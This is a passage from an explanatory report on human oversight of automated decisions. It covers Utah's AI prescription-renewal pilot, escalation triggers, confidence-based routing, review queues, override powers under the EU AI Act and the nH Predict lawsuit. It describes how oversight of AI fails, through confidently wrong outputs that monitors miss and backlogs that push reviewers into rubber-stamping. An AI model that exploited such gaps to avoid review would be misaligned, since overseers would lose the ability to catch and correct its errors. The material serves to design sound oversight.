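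Other accounts describe the phases differently. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a report that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of only 10% of cases. Anyone approving a phase needs one definition of it, because reviewing 1,000 patients' renewals provides much stronger evidence than reviewing a tenth of them.

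In May, while the pilot was still in phase one, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information on the rest. A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. At least one of the two physicians considered 97% of all the renewal recommendations appropriate. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a physician, who found 31% of these referrals overcautious.

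The 97% figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved. A second review of the approvals might have raised new doubts. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged the information that the AI had gathered, so they could have missed anything it failed to ask about. The state has begun an independent evaluation. It also told its medical board, in its *Healthcare AI* slides, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but the American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe for independent use on real patients.

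Even if none of the 250 patients in phase one received a wrong renewal, the true rate of wrong renewals could still be about 1.2%. The phase also averages little more than one patient for each of the 192 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the people who choose to use the AI may also differ from those who would use it later.

The memorandum, dated 6 May 2026, proposed treating drugs differently according to risk. It recommended removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and similar drugs from the list. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would first ask about bleeding, recent procedures and other medicines, and the request would go to a physician if there were any warning sign. In the cost test, *L* is much larger for a blood thinner than for a hay fever tablet, so review can be worthwhile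 for the blood thinner but not for the tablet.

Doctronic's terms of service excluded liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the same memorandum, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. A company that pays at most a few hundred dollars for a serious mistake has little financial reason to keep its reviewers.

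The sharpest disagreement was about what review Utah would lose. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it started. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

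In its memorandum, the policy office compared the AI with how renewals often work in practice. Covering doctors may approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation. An estimated 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so for some patients the alternative to the AI may be a long wait or no renewal at all. But the office also conceded that up-to-date test results matter most in chronic illness. Both sides could be partly right, because a quick approval from a queue may protect patients very little while a proper reassessment protects them a great deal. Settling the question for Utah would require measuring how often physicians' ordinary refill reviews change a prescription for good reason.

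The state's evidence on safety is reassuring but limited. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office said the benefits had not yet been robustly shown. Later changes to the AI could also make the early results less relevant. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The 91% agreement rate might not hold for the retuned version. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello warns that vendors may be able to make significant changes after approval with less scrutiny than they faced initially.

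Utah nevertheless expanded the programme in October 2026, approving three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

### California's permits for driverless cars

California requires manufacturers to get a separate permit before they take the safety driver out of a self-driving car. Under rules that the state adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer first tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, and only then applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, and prepare a safety case,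 a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules do not change, according to Covington's *California’s new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

The mileage figures, like the patient numbers in Utah's agreement, set how much testing a company must do but don't set a standard for how well its AI must perform. By the same approximation as for benefit claims, driving 50,000 miles without a crash supports a crash rate below about one per 17,000 miles. Serious crashes are far rarer than that among human drivers, so the miles alone can't show that a driverless car is as safe as a person, and the company has to make the rest of the argument in its safety case.

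It also matters where the vehicle drives those miles. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* describes an earlier proposal for heavy vehicles that called for testing in all the conditions where the manufacturer intends the vehicle to operate, with at least 100,000 of the 500,000 miles driven in California. Testing a truck only on dry motorways provides little evidence about how it drives in fog, just as a sample of employees' claims provides little evidence about claims from the self-employed.

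When a manufacturer interprets miles driven with a safety driver, it also has to work out whether the car would have crashed if the driver hadn't taken over. Otherwise it will credit the software with avoiding accidents that the driver prevented. The benefits agency would make the same mistake if it judged the AI by letters its caseworkers had corrected.

Driverless operation still involves people, and the rules set training and qualification standards for staff who drive or assist vehicles remotely. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If problems appear, the DMV can limit the size of a fleet or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it drives. The benefits agency could likewise plan to send self-employed claimants' files back to caseworkers if the error rate on those files rises, while the AI keeps deciding the simpler claims.

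## How cases are escalated to a person

An escalation path is the set of rules that send a case to a person, or from one person to a more senior one. Under Plan A, the benefits agency has a very simple path. It picks 100 claims at random each day for its two caseworkers to read. The agency could send them the doubtful claims instead, but it would have to decide what counts as doubtful and what happens to a claim while it waits for review.

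### The parts of an escalation path

A complete path has six parts. The table fills them in for a self-employed person whose claim the AI would refuse.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What sends the case up | The AI would refuse a self-employed claimant |
| Who receives it | A caseworker who can read business accounts |
| What that person sees | The full file, the AI's decision and the reason for the escalation |
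| Time limit | Two working days |
| What happens to the decision meanwhile | The agency sends no refusal, and any existing benefit continues |
| Default if nobody answers | The case passes to the team manager, and the refusal still does not take effect |

Written procedures often cover only part of the escalation process. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a template for state agencies, covers what people must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. It has no entry for a time limit or for what happens by default if nobody responds. That may be enough for a draft document, which stays unsent until somebody approves it, but a system that decides claims all day needs both.

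The default matters most when staff are busiest. If the AI's decision takes effect after two days of silence, a backlog means escalated cases go unreviewed, even though no manager decided to cut review. If the decision waits instead, the backlog causes delays, which claimants and managers can at least see. Waiting can do harm too, since a new claimant may have no other income. The sensible default is the outcome that does the least damage if it turns out to be wrong. The agency could pay the new claimant provisionally, at the risk of having to ask for the money back. A bank that suspects fraud would do better to hold the transfer, because stolen money is hard to recover.

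A law may set the time limit, as in Colorado, which allows 45 days for a requested review. An organisation's own limit should depend on how soon the harm begins, which may be within days for somebody facing eviction.

### Six triggers and what each one misses

| Trigger | Example at the agency | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The AI puts the chance that its decision is right at 55% | Errors that the AI makes with high confidence |
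| High stakes | A refusal would end a family's only income | Small errors that recur in many claims |
| Unusual input | The claimant is paid in a foreign currency | Errors in files that look ordinary |
| Rule or legal category | The claimant is under 18 | Cases that nobody foresaw, or that the AI put in the wrong category |
| Complaint | The claimant appeals | People who do not complain, and errors in the claimant's favour |
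| Random selection | Chance picks the claim | Most errors, because most claims go unread |

Several of these triggers work only if the software detects that something is wrong. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the belief that systems will hand atypical cases to people as a flawed assumption. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky, so it could not warn the driver, and the crash was fatal. Similarly, a benefits system that misses a letter in the file will process the claim as a simple one. EDPS suggests building in checks for specific warning signs, such as income records that conflict with what the claimant declared, but these checks help only with problems that the designers anticipated.

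Software that learns to recognise exceptional cases can go out of date. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, tested this on film ratings, treating a rating as exceptional if the main model had predicted it badly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.71 on the data it had learned from and about 0.62 on new data. An agency that uses such software to trigger escalation should therefore retest it after the benefit rules or the mix of claimants change.

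Ranking cases by priority can also exclude a whole type of error. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 720 AI answers, half of them wrong, of which reviewers could check only 144. One queue ranked answers only by the risk of error. Another also took into account how serious an error would be and how easily a reviewer could correct it. Reviewers received almost the same number of wrong answers from each queue, but the available evidence could correct about 102 of those in the second, compared with 43 in the first. However, the second queue excluded every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because such errors are hard to correct. An organisation that used this queue alone would never learn how common those errors were.

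Using several triggers together reduces these gaps. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) describes a language model that sorted medical papers for research reviews. How often it expressed doubt did not track how often a separate statistical model marked papers as doubtful, so the two signals seem to detect different difficulties. The language model also changed none of its decisions when it was asked again with extra context on the papers it had been unsure about. This suggests that a second look by the same AI is a poor substitute for a person.

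### Routing by confidence

A confidence score estimates the chance that a decision is right. A developer can ask the model for a number, calculate one from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The score is an attractive trigger for escalation because a computer can easily rank every case by it.

Suppose the agency sends caseworkers the 100 claims in which the AI is least confident, instead of 100 random ones. If these contain 60% of the day's 40 errors, the caseworkers see 24 errors instead of about 4, for the same amount of work.

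The 60% is an assumption, and the true figure depends on how well the score separates right decisions from wrong ones. *Pinocchio* (2026) presents a method for estimating a model's uncertainty. In one test, reviewing the least certain half of the answers caught 83% of the errors, while reviewing a random half would catch about 50%. But 27 of the 571 answers the method marked as reliable were wrong.

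A score based on past reviews may work better than the AI's self-assessment for choosing which cases a person should review. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini work out which stage of treatment 136 cancer patients had reached. Clinicians had already judged the same records, so the researchers could simulate different ways of choosing which patients to review. They measured how many reviews each method needed to leave no more than 5% of patients with an uncorrected mistake.

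| How the simulation chose patients | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| By how often clinicians had overruled similar judgements | 44.6% |
| By perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The model's confidence scores were of limited use because 96% of them were at least 8 out of 10. Clinicians' corrections were more informative because the errors clustered, with judgements about transplants making up 9% of the total but 34% of the mistakes. The benefits agency could use its own records in the same way and would soon find that claims from self-employed people need more attention.

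Catching nearly every error takes a lot of human review. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested software that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case. After tuning, the software sent a person 96.3% of the cases it would have gotten wrong, up from 72.1%. But the published error rates imply that it decided only about one in six cases itself, down from just over one in four.

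### Errors made with high confidence

An AI can give a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports how often three assistants answered a legal case wrongly while rating their confidence at 9 or more out of 10. This happened in 6.7% of cases for ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. A rule that escalated only answers rated below 9 would not have sent any of these errors to a person.

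Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not catch every wrong answer. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three small open models questions about company accounts, then had each model answer some of them eight more times. Wang estimates that even when all eight repeats agreed with the original answer, between 15% and 23% of those answers were wrong.

Wang then simulated a reviewer who could read 20% of the answers, starting with those that the models' ordinary confidence signals ranked lowest. The reviewer saw between 7% and 25% of the confidently wrong answers. A random 20% would have included about 20% of them, so for these errors the ranking was at best slightly better than chance, and clearly worse for one model. A detector that used the models' internal activity did better, at 26% to 40%, but it requires direct access to the model, which customers of a provider's online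 service do not have. Detectors trained on one set of financial questions also performed worse on another.

Some organisations may prefer to send doubtful cases to a larger AI before involving a person. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), larger models corrected about 15% to 18% of smaller models' answers on a multilingual reasoning test, but those corrections were not concentrated among low-confidence answers. Both models were wrong on about two-thirds of the questions, so agreement between two AIs is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks.

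Risk scores in medicine leave a similar gap. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest score. Based on the figures in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the same rule would have sent about 55% of the mammograms that preceded a cancer found between screenings to only one radiologist, although some of those tumours may not have been visible yet.

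### Why some cases should still go up at random

If the caseworkers read only the 100 claims with the lowest confidence scores and find 24 errors, they cannot tell whether the other 900 contain 16 errors or 160. Without knowing the total, the agency could not calculate that its score catches 60% of errors.

The caseworkers could solve this by reading the 80 claims with the lowest confidence scores and 20 drawn at random from the other 920. If errors are at least as common among those 80 as among the next 20, the 80 would contain at least 19 of the 24 errors in the lowest 100, so the agency would miss at most five that it would otherwise have caught. That leaves about 21 errors a day in the other 920 claims. In a month of 20 working days, the caseworkers would read 400 of those claims at random and find about nine errors. If they found 30, the agency would know that the claims outside the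 lowest 80 contained roughly 70 errors a day.

One month gives only a rough estimate, since chance alone could easily produce anywhere from four to fifteen errors. The agency could combine several months, or draw more of the sample from groups it worries about, as long as it corrects for that oversampling when it calculates the total.

A system that learns from its reviewers also needs them to check some answers that seem safe. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies software that learns when to consult an expert. The software finds out whether an answer was right only if it sends the answer for review. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the software may treat such answers as safe and stop sending them. It then never receives the corrections that would change its estimate. The paper's method guards against this by assuming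 that the AI is less reliable than it looks until enough reviews show otherwise. Random checks guard against the same mistake, and they also work when reliability changes later.

### When the queue fills up

The agency can fix the number of cases it reviews by always taking the 100 least confident. If it escalates every claim below 80% confidence instead, the number varies from day to day. A simple queueing model gives the average time between a case's arrival and its completion. If reviewers can handle *m* cases a day and *a* arrive, the time in days is

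1 / (*m* − *a*)

With a capacity of 100 cases and a working day of seven and a half hours, the model gives these results:

| Cases arriving a day | Average time to clear a case | Average number in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days (about 23 minutes) | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 days (45 minutes) | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 days (an hour and a half) | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |

When arrivals rise by a tenth, from 90 to 99, each case takes ten times as long, because reviewers who are almost fully occupied have no spare time to catch up after a busy morning.

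The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that reviewers take them in order, and that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also treats the two caseworkers as one person working twice as fast, which makes little difference here. Waits would be longer if the AI decided all its claims overnight and delivered the doubtful ones at nine o'clock, and shorter if every review took exactly nine minutes, but in both cases they would still rise steeply near full capacity. The figures are long-run averages. At 99 cases a day, a queue that started empty would take months to reach its average length, so a trial of a few weeks would make the arrangement look better than it is.

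Above 100 arrivals a day there is no stable average. If 110 cases arrive each day, the backlog grows by ten a day and reaches 200 after a month. Managers who cannot hire more staff can easily shorten it in two ways. They can press caseworkers to work faster, and the fastest course is usually to approve what the AI decided. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a reviewer who disagrees with a system may have to justify that decision more fully than one who agrees. Managers can also raise the threshold for escalation, for example by sending reviewers only claims on which the AI's confidence is below 70%. The queue then looks healthy because the missing cases are decided automatically.

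Heavy workloads and pressure from managers can weaken a person's power to override an algorithm, as happened in Poland's job centres. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes.

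Adjusting the threshold to the backlog can be justified. In the model that Saketos and colleagues studied, a case should go to an expert only if the expected harm from an AI error outweighs the burden of the review, including the delay to later cases. The best threshold therefore depends on the length of the queue, and a method that ignored the queue did much worse when experts were overloaded. But adjusting the threshold gives a claimant who applies on a busy day less protection than one with an identical claim on a quiet day. The agency should at least exempt cases that the law requires a person to review, and record every change of threshold as a change in human oversight.

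A more cautious AI can still refer more claims than caseworkers can read. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) let an older, small model decline to answer factual questions. Confident errors fell from 21.1% of all questions to 2.8%, but the model answered only 42.7%. At that rate, the benefits agency's AI would pass 573 claims a day to caseworkers who can read 100.

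The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes limiting the workload for each shift and giving staff no other duties during oversight work. A workload limit keeps overload visible because excess cases stay in the queue rather than being rushed through. The agency could set the limit at 45 cases per caseworker, which would leave a tenth of their time for difficult files.

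### Above the first reviewer

Some cases need more than one caseworker can give them. The table shows how the agency might arrange the higher levels.

| Level | What reaches it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Every case that a trigger selects | Whether the decision is right |
| Specialist | Medical evidence, business accounts, disputes over the rules | The point that the caseworker could not resolve |
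| Accountable manager | Disagreements, overdue cases, the same error in several files | The final decision, staffing and thresholds |
| Oversight board | Signs of a fault that affects many claimants | Whether the system keeps running |

EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker for when two reviewers disagree, or when a reviewer disagrees with a system that reports high confidence, with escalation to senior management if necessary. The tie-breaker should not simply favour the system, because a caseworker who disagrees with a system reporting 98% confidence may have found the kind of error that confidence-based routing misses.

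For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the checklist calls for more than one person to review each case independently. The second reviewer can check the first one's conclusion, or both can decide without knowing the other's view. Deciding separately better protects against one reviewer's first impression influencing the other, but either arrangement takes more staff time. If two people each spend nine minutes reading every file, the agency's two caseworkers can handle 50 cases a day instead of 100.

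Staff should be able to skip levels when they escalate a serious problem. Suppose a caseworker notices at four o'clock on a Friday that the AI has started to count a one-off hardship grant as regular income, and the resulting refusals go out at five. A board that meets once a month can't act in time, so the escalation path needs a named person who can act within the hour, and a deputy in case that person is away. The next section covers what that person may stop or reverse.

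### Records and reports to the provider

For each escalated case, the agency should record which trigger selected it, when it arrived, when somebody opened the file, who decided it, what they decided, and why. It should also record whether the time limit ran out and the default applied. A manager can then count the cases nobody reached in time, which are often the earliest sign of an overloaded queue.

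The Oregon template accepts existing approvals, such as a signature or a closed ticket, as enough documentation for many uses, which establishes who is responsible without much paperwork. But a closed ticket does not show whether the reviewer disagreed with the AI, so an agency that relies on tickets cannot measure how well its triggers work. EDPS recommends recording and analysing every override, and auditing a set share of decision logs, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. An agency that audited only refusals would miss payments to people who do not qualify.

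The agency can correct a claim but may be unable to fix the model, so it has to report some findings to the provider. A useful report describes the pattern, gives examples without personal details and estimates how many claimants it affects. DLA Piper advises customers to specify in the contract which logs they will receive, whether the logs record overrides and the reasons for them, and who may pause the system and how quickly. The provider should also tell the agency about updates, because a new version can make its triggers and training outdated.

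Reviewers' corrections need checking before they are used to retrain the AI. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's guidance on auditing AI, warns that reviewers' mistakes can introduce new errors into the system. It recommends logging what reviewers considered when they challenged a decision, and keeping the provider's review process separate from the deployer's. If a caseworker wrongly refuses ten claimants with foreign income and the provider trains the AI on those decisions, the AI may start refusing such claimants with high confidence, and so without escalating them to a person.

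## Who may override the system, and what that power includes

Override authority is the power to disregard, change or reverse an AI decision, or to stop the system. The caseworker who notices the hardship-grant error at four o'clock on a Friday holds only part of that power. They can correct the claims in their own queue, perhaps two or three, but another 30 wrong refusals will still go out at five. If the error began on Wednesday, 60 more claimants have already been wrongly refused. The agency needs somebody else to use the rest of the override authority before the weekend.

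### Four powers

| Power | Example at the agency | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard an output | A caseworker ignores the AI's income figure and works it out from the file | The same mistake in every other file |
| Change a decision | A caseworker turns a refusal into a payment before the letter goes out | Letters that have already gone |
| Reverse a decision in effect | The agency withdraws Wednesday's refusal and pays the arrears | Harm in the meantime, such as missed rent |
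| Stop the system | A manager prevents the AI from deciding any more claims | Decisions it has already made |

An organisation can give these powers to different people. A duty manager may be able to halt the system but not know enough benefit law to decide a claim. Reversing a decision may need more seniority than changing one, because money may already have been paid. Paying arrears to a claimant is simple, but recovering money from somebody who has spent it can do serious harm. The agency might therefore let caseworkers reverse refusals alone but require a senior colleague's agreement before anyone reverses a payment.

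Stopping the system affects the most people and is often the hardest power to use. If the agency switches off the AI, its two caseworkers can decide 100 claims a day while the other 900 wait. A manager who knows this will hesitate, so the agency should also prepare narrower stops, such as holding all refusals or only the claims that include a hardship grant. Holding only the hardship grant claims would keep back the 30 wrong letters and probably leave a backlog the caseworkers could clear on Monday.

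### Authority on paper and in practice

Advisers in Poland's job centres had the formal power to change a job seeker's category, but some managers discouraged or prohibited such changes. To use an override power, a person needs time, information, a working control, and confidence that using it will not count against them.

| Condition | How it can fail | How the agency can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Letters go out ten minutes after the reviewer sees the decisions | Compare the time available with the time a review takes |
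| Information | The screen shows the AI's income figure but not the payslips | Ask a reviewer to trace one figure to its source |
| A working control | The stop button freezes the screen while the letters keep printing | Rehearse a stop on a quiet day and time it |
| No penalty | Appraisals treat a high number of overrides as poor performance | Compare the appraisals of equally accurate staff who override often and seldom |

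Outsiders find most of this hard to verify. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act requires a person who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present. A regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the organisation assigned and trained someone. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has an interest in the problem, but the observation is sound. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A record of one rehearsal in which someone stopped the system, including how long it took, would be better evidence.

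### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act makes the provider build the means of control and the deployer find people to use them. Article 14(4), in the European Commission's current text, covers the provider's side. Overseers of a high-risk system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
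- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Reversing an AI system's output may help a claimant less than reversing the decision based on it. If the caseworker corrects the AI's entry three weeks after a refusal, the record is right, but the claimant still needs the arrears. The right to that money has to come from other law, such as the rules on benefit appeals.

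The safe state depends on the system. For the agency, it would mean issuing no new refusals and continuing existing payments. A stop button that also froze payments could hurt more people than the error it was meant to contain.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the regulator.

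This duty falls on the organisation, and the article does not specify which employee may carry it out. A caseworker might know that the system should stop and still have to find a manager who agrees. The Act also does not expressly forbid punishing overseers for an override. Its whistleblower provision covers people who report breaches of the Act, but overturning a refusal is part of a caseworker's ordinary work.

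People who oversee an AI system may lack information they need because its provider does not have it either. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines, in collaboration with a bank, hiring software built on another company's general-purpose model. The software's provider may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's maker, which makes it hard for the employer using the software to oversee it. A recruiter at that employer has the authority to reject a ranking but little basis for deciding when to do so.

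### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so either of them can block the action.

Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one in five false matches and wrongly rejects one in twenty true ones. With one checker, 20% of false matches lead to action. If two checkers must independently accept a match, that falls to 4%, but the share of true matches rejected rises from 5% to almost 10%. This is worthwhile if a false match means that security guards detain the wrong person. The word "separately" matters because the benefit shrinks if the second checker sees the first one's answer and tends to agree with it.

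The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or affect somebody's right to stay in a country.

### Protection for staff who override

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects the overseer's job, which the AI Act does not. It applies to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which use algorithms to assign work, set pay and dismiss workers. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

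Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, "including for overriding automated decisions". Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise treat them badly for doing this job.

The directive also covers decisions before and after they take effect:

- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.
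- The worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
- If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.
- The platform must also prevent similar decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the system or no longer using it.

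The platform's deadline for correcting a mistake can pass before its reply to the worker is due. It has two weeks from the worker's request to reply, but only two weeks from the original decision to correct a mistake. If a driver asks for a review on day ten, the platform could reply on time on day 24, ten days after the correction was due.

The protection against penalties will be harder to enforce when the pressure on reviewers is indirect. A platform that dismisses a reviewer for reopening too many accounts has clearly broken the rule. A platform that lets the reviewer's temporary contract expire, or pays bonuses for closing cases quickly, may discourage overrides just as much and leave much less evidence.

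Most of these reviewers can't rely on the protection yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that all but four missed it. Simet and Bacciarelli had named three of the four, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, the day before the deadline passed, when about half of the other countries were debating bills. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) points to Lithuania as the fourth.

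A directive binds governments, so employees of a private company generally cannot enforce it against their employer until national law includes the same right. The European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

### Intervention and shutdown in US guidance

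In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for significant decisions. Where practicable, the system must have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of serious harm. Agencies must also train the system's operators and, where appropriate, give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If an agency cannot make a system meet the memorandum's minimum practices, it must safely stop using the system unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

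These duties cover all four powers, but the memorandum leaves each agency to decide which employees hold them. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, covers that question in more detail. The framework is voluntary and lists outcomes for organisations to aim at. Under one of these, Manage 2.4, an organisation has mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and the people responsible for doing so know that they are responsible.

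Superseding a system means having something else take over its work, and the benefits agency has nothing that can do this. If it kept an older, simpler version of the software ready, or had an agreement to borrow caseworkers from a neighbouring office, its manager could switch off the AI without making 900 claimants a day wait.

The power to stop a system only when it departs from its intended use does not cover some failures. Australia's Robodebt software averaged people's income exactly as the government intended, so an official with only that power would have had no grounds to stop it. An organisation should also authorise stopping a system that works as designed but harms people.

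### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns staff who allegedly had authority they could not use. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages post-hospital care for members of private Medicare plans. Its nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility by comparing the patient with past ones. Gene Lokken, 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022, and the insurer stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days. The family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

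Lokken's estate and other patients or their representatives are suing, and allege in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that the company does not let employees deviate from the tool's recommendations, and disciplines or dismisses those who do. Potter, a critic of the industry, cites reporting by the news site STAT that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, staff would have had to offset longer stays with shorter ones.

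UnitedHealth Group denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but may not deny it. If they cannot establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who decide individually and without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators do use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's stay, though the company says the schedule depends on their clinical judgement.

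On this account, the coordinators' power can only help patients. But if approving more days than the tool projected counted against the coordinators, referring the case to a physician would be safer for them. The physician might then refuse further care without looking at the prediction. In that case, it could be true both that a physician made every refusal independently, as the company says, and that the prediction influenced whose care came up for refusal and when, as the patients say.

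The published figures are inconclusive. The plaintiffs cite a US Senate report that found the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. But naviHealth took over these reviews in July 2019, so it is hard to separate the tool's effect from that of the new reviewers. The "90% error rate" often reported in the case is weaker evidence. Potter explains that it is the share of appealed denials that were later overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients who were denied appealed. Those patients probably had unusually strong cases.

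A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 but let two contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the insurer to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians involved. The insurer must also produce documents about its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, but not the source code. The appraisal and pay records suit the question because they can show whether staff were free to disagree.

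No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

### Who answers for a wrong override

Suppose a caseworker overrides the system's correct refusal, and the agency pays €1,000 to somebody who does not qualify. The agency should answer for the loss to the public, because it chose the tool, the staff and the time allowed for each case. Whether it may discipline the caseworker should depend on what they could have known and how carefully they worked, since even a careful reviewer will sometimes be wrong.

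Compensation for injured people is less settled. Bauer notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 and has not planned a replacement. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, covers defective products. A caseworker's mistaken override is not a product defect, so anyone harmed by one would usually have to bring a claim against the agency under national law.

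The way an organisation assigns blame also affects which decisions its reviewers override. Suppose a caseworker wants only to avoid blame and believes that the AI is wrong with probability *q*. If a wrong override brings expected blame *B* and a wrong approval brings expected blame *A*, overriding is the safer choice only when

*q* > *B* / (*A* + *B*)

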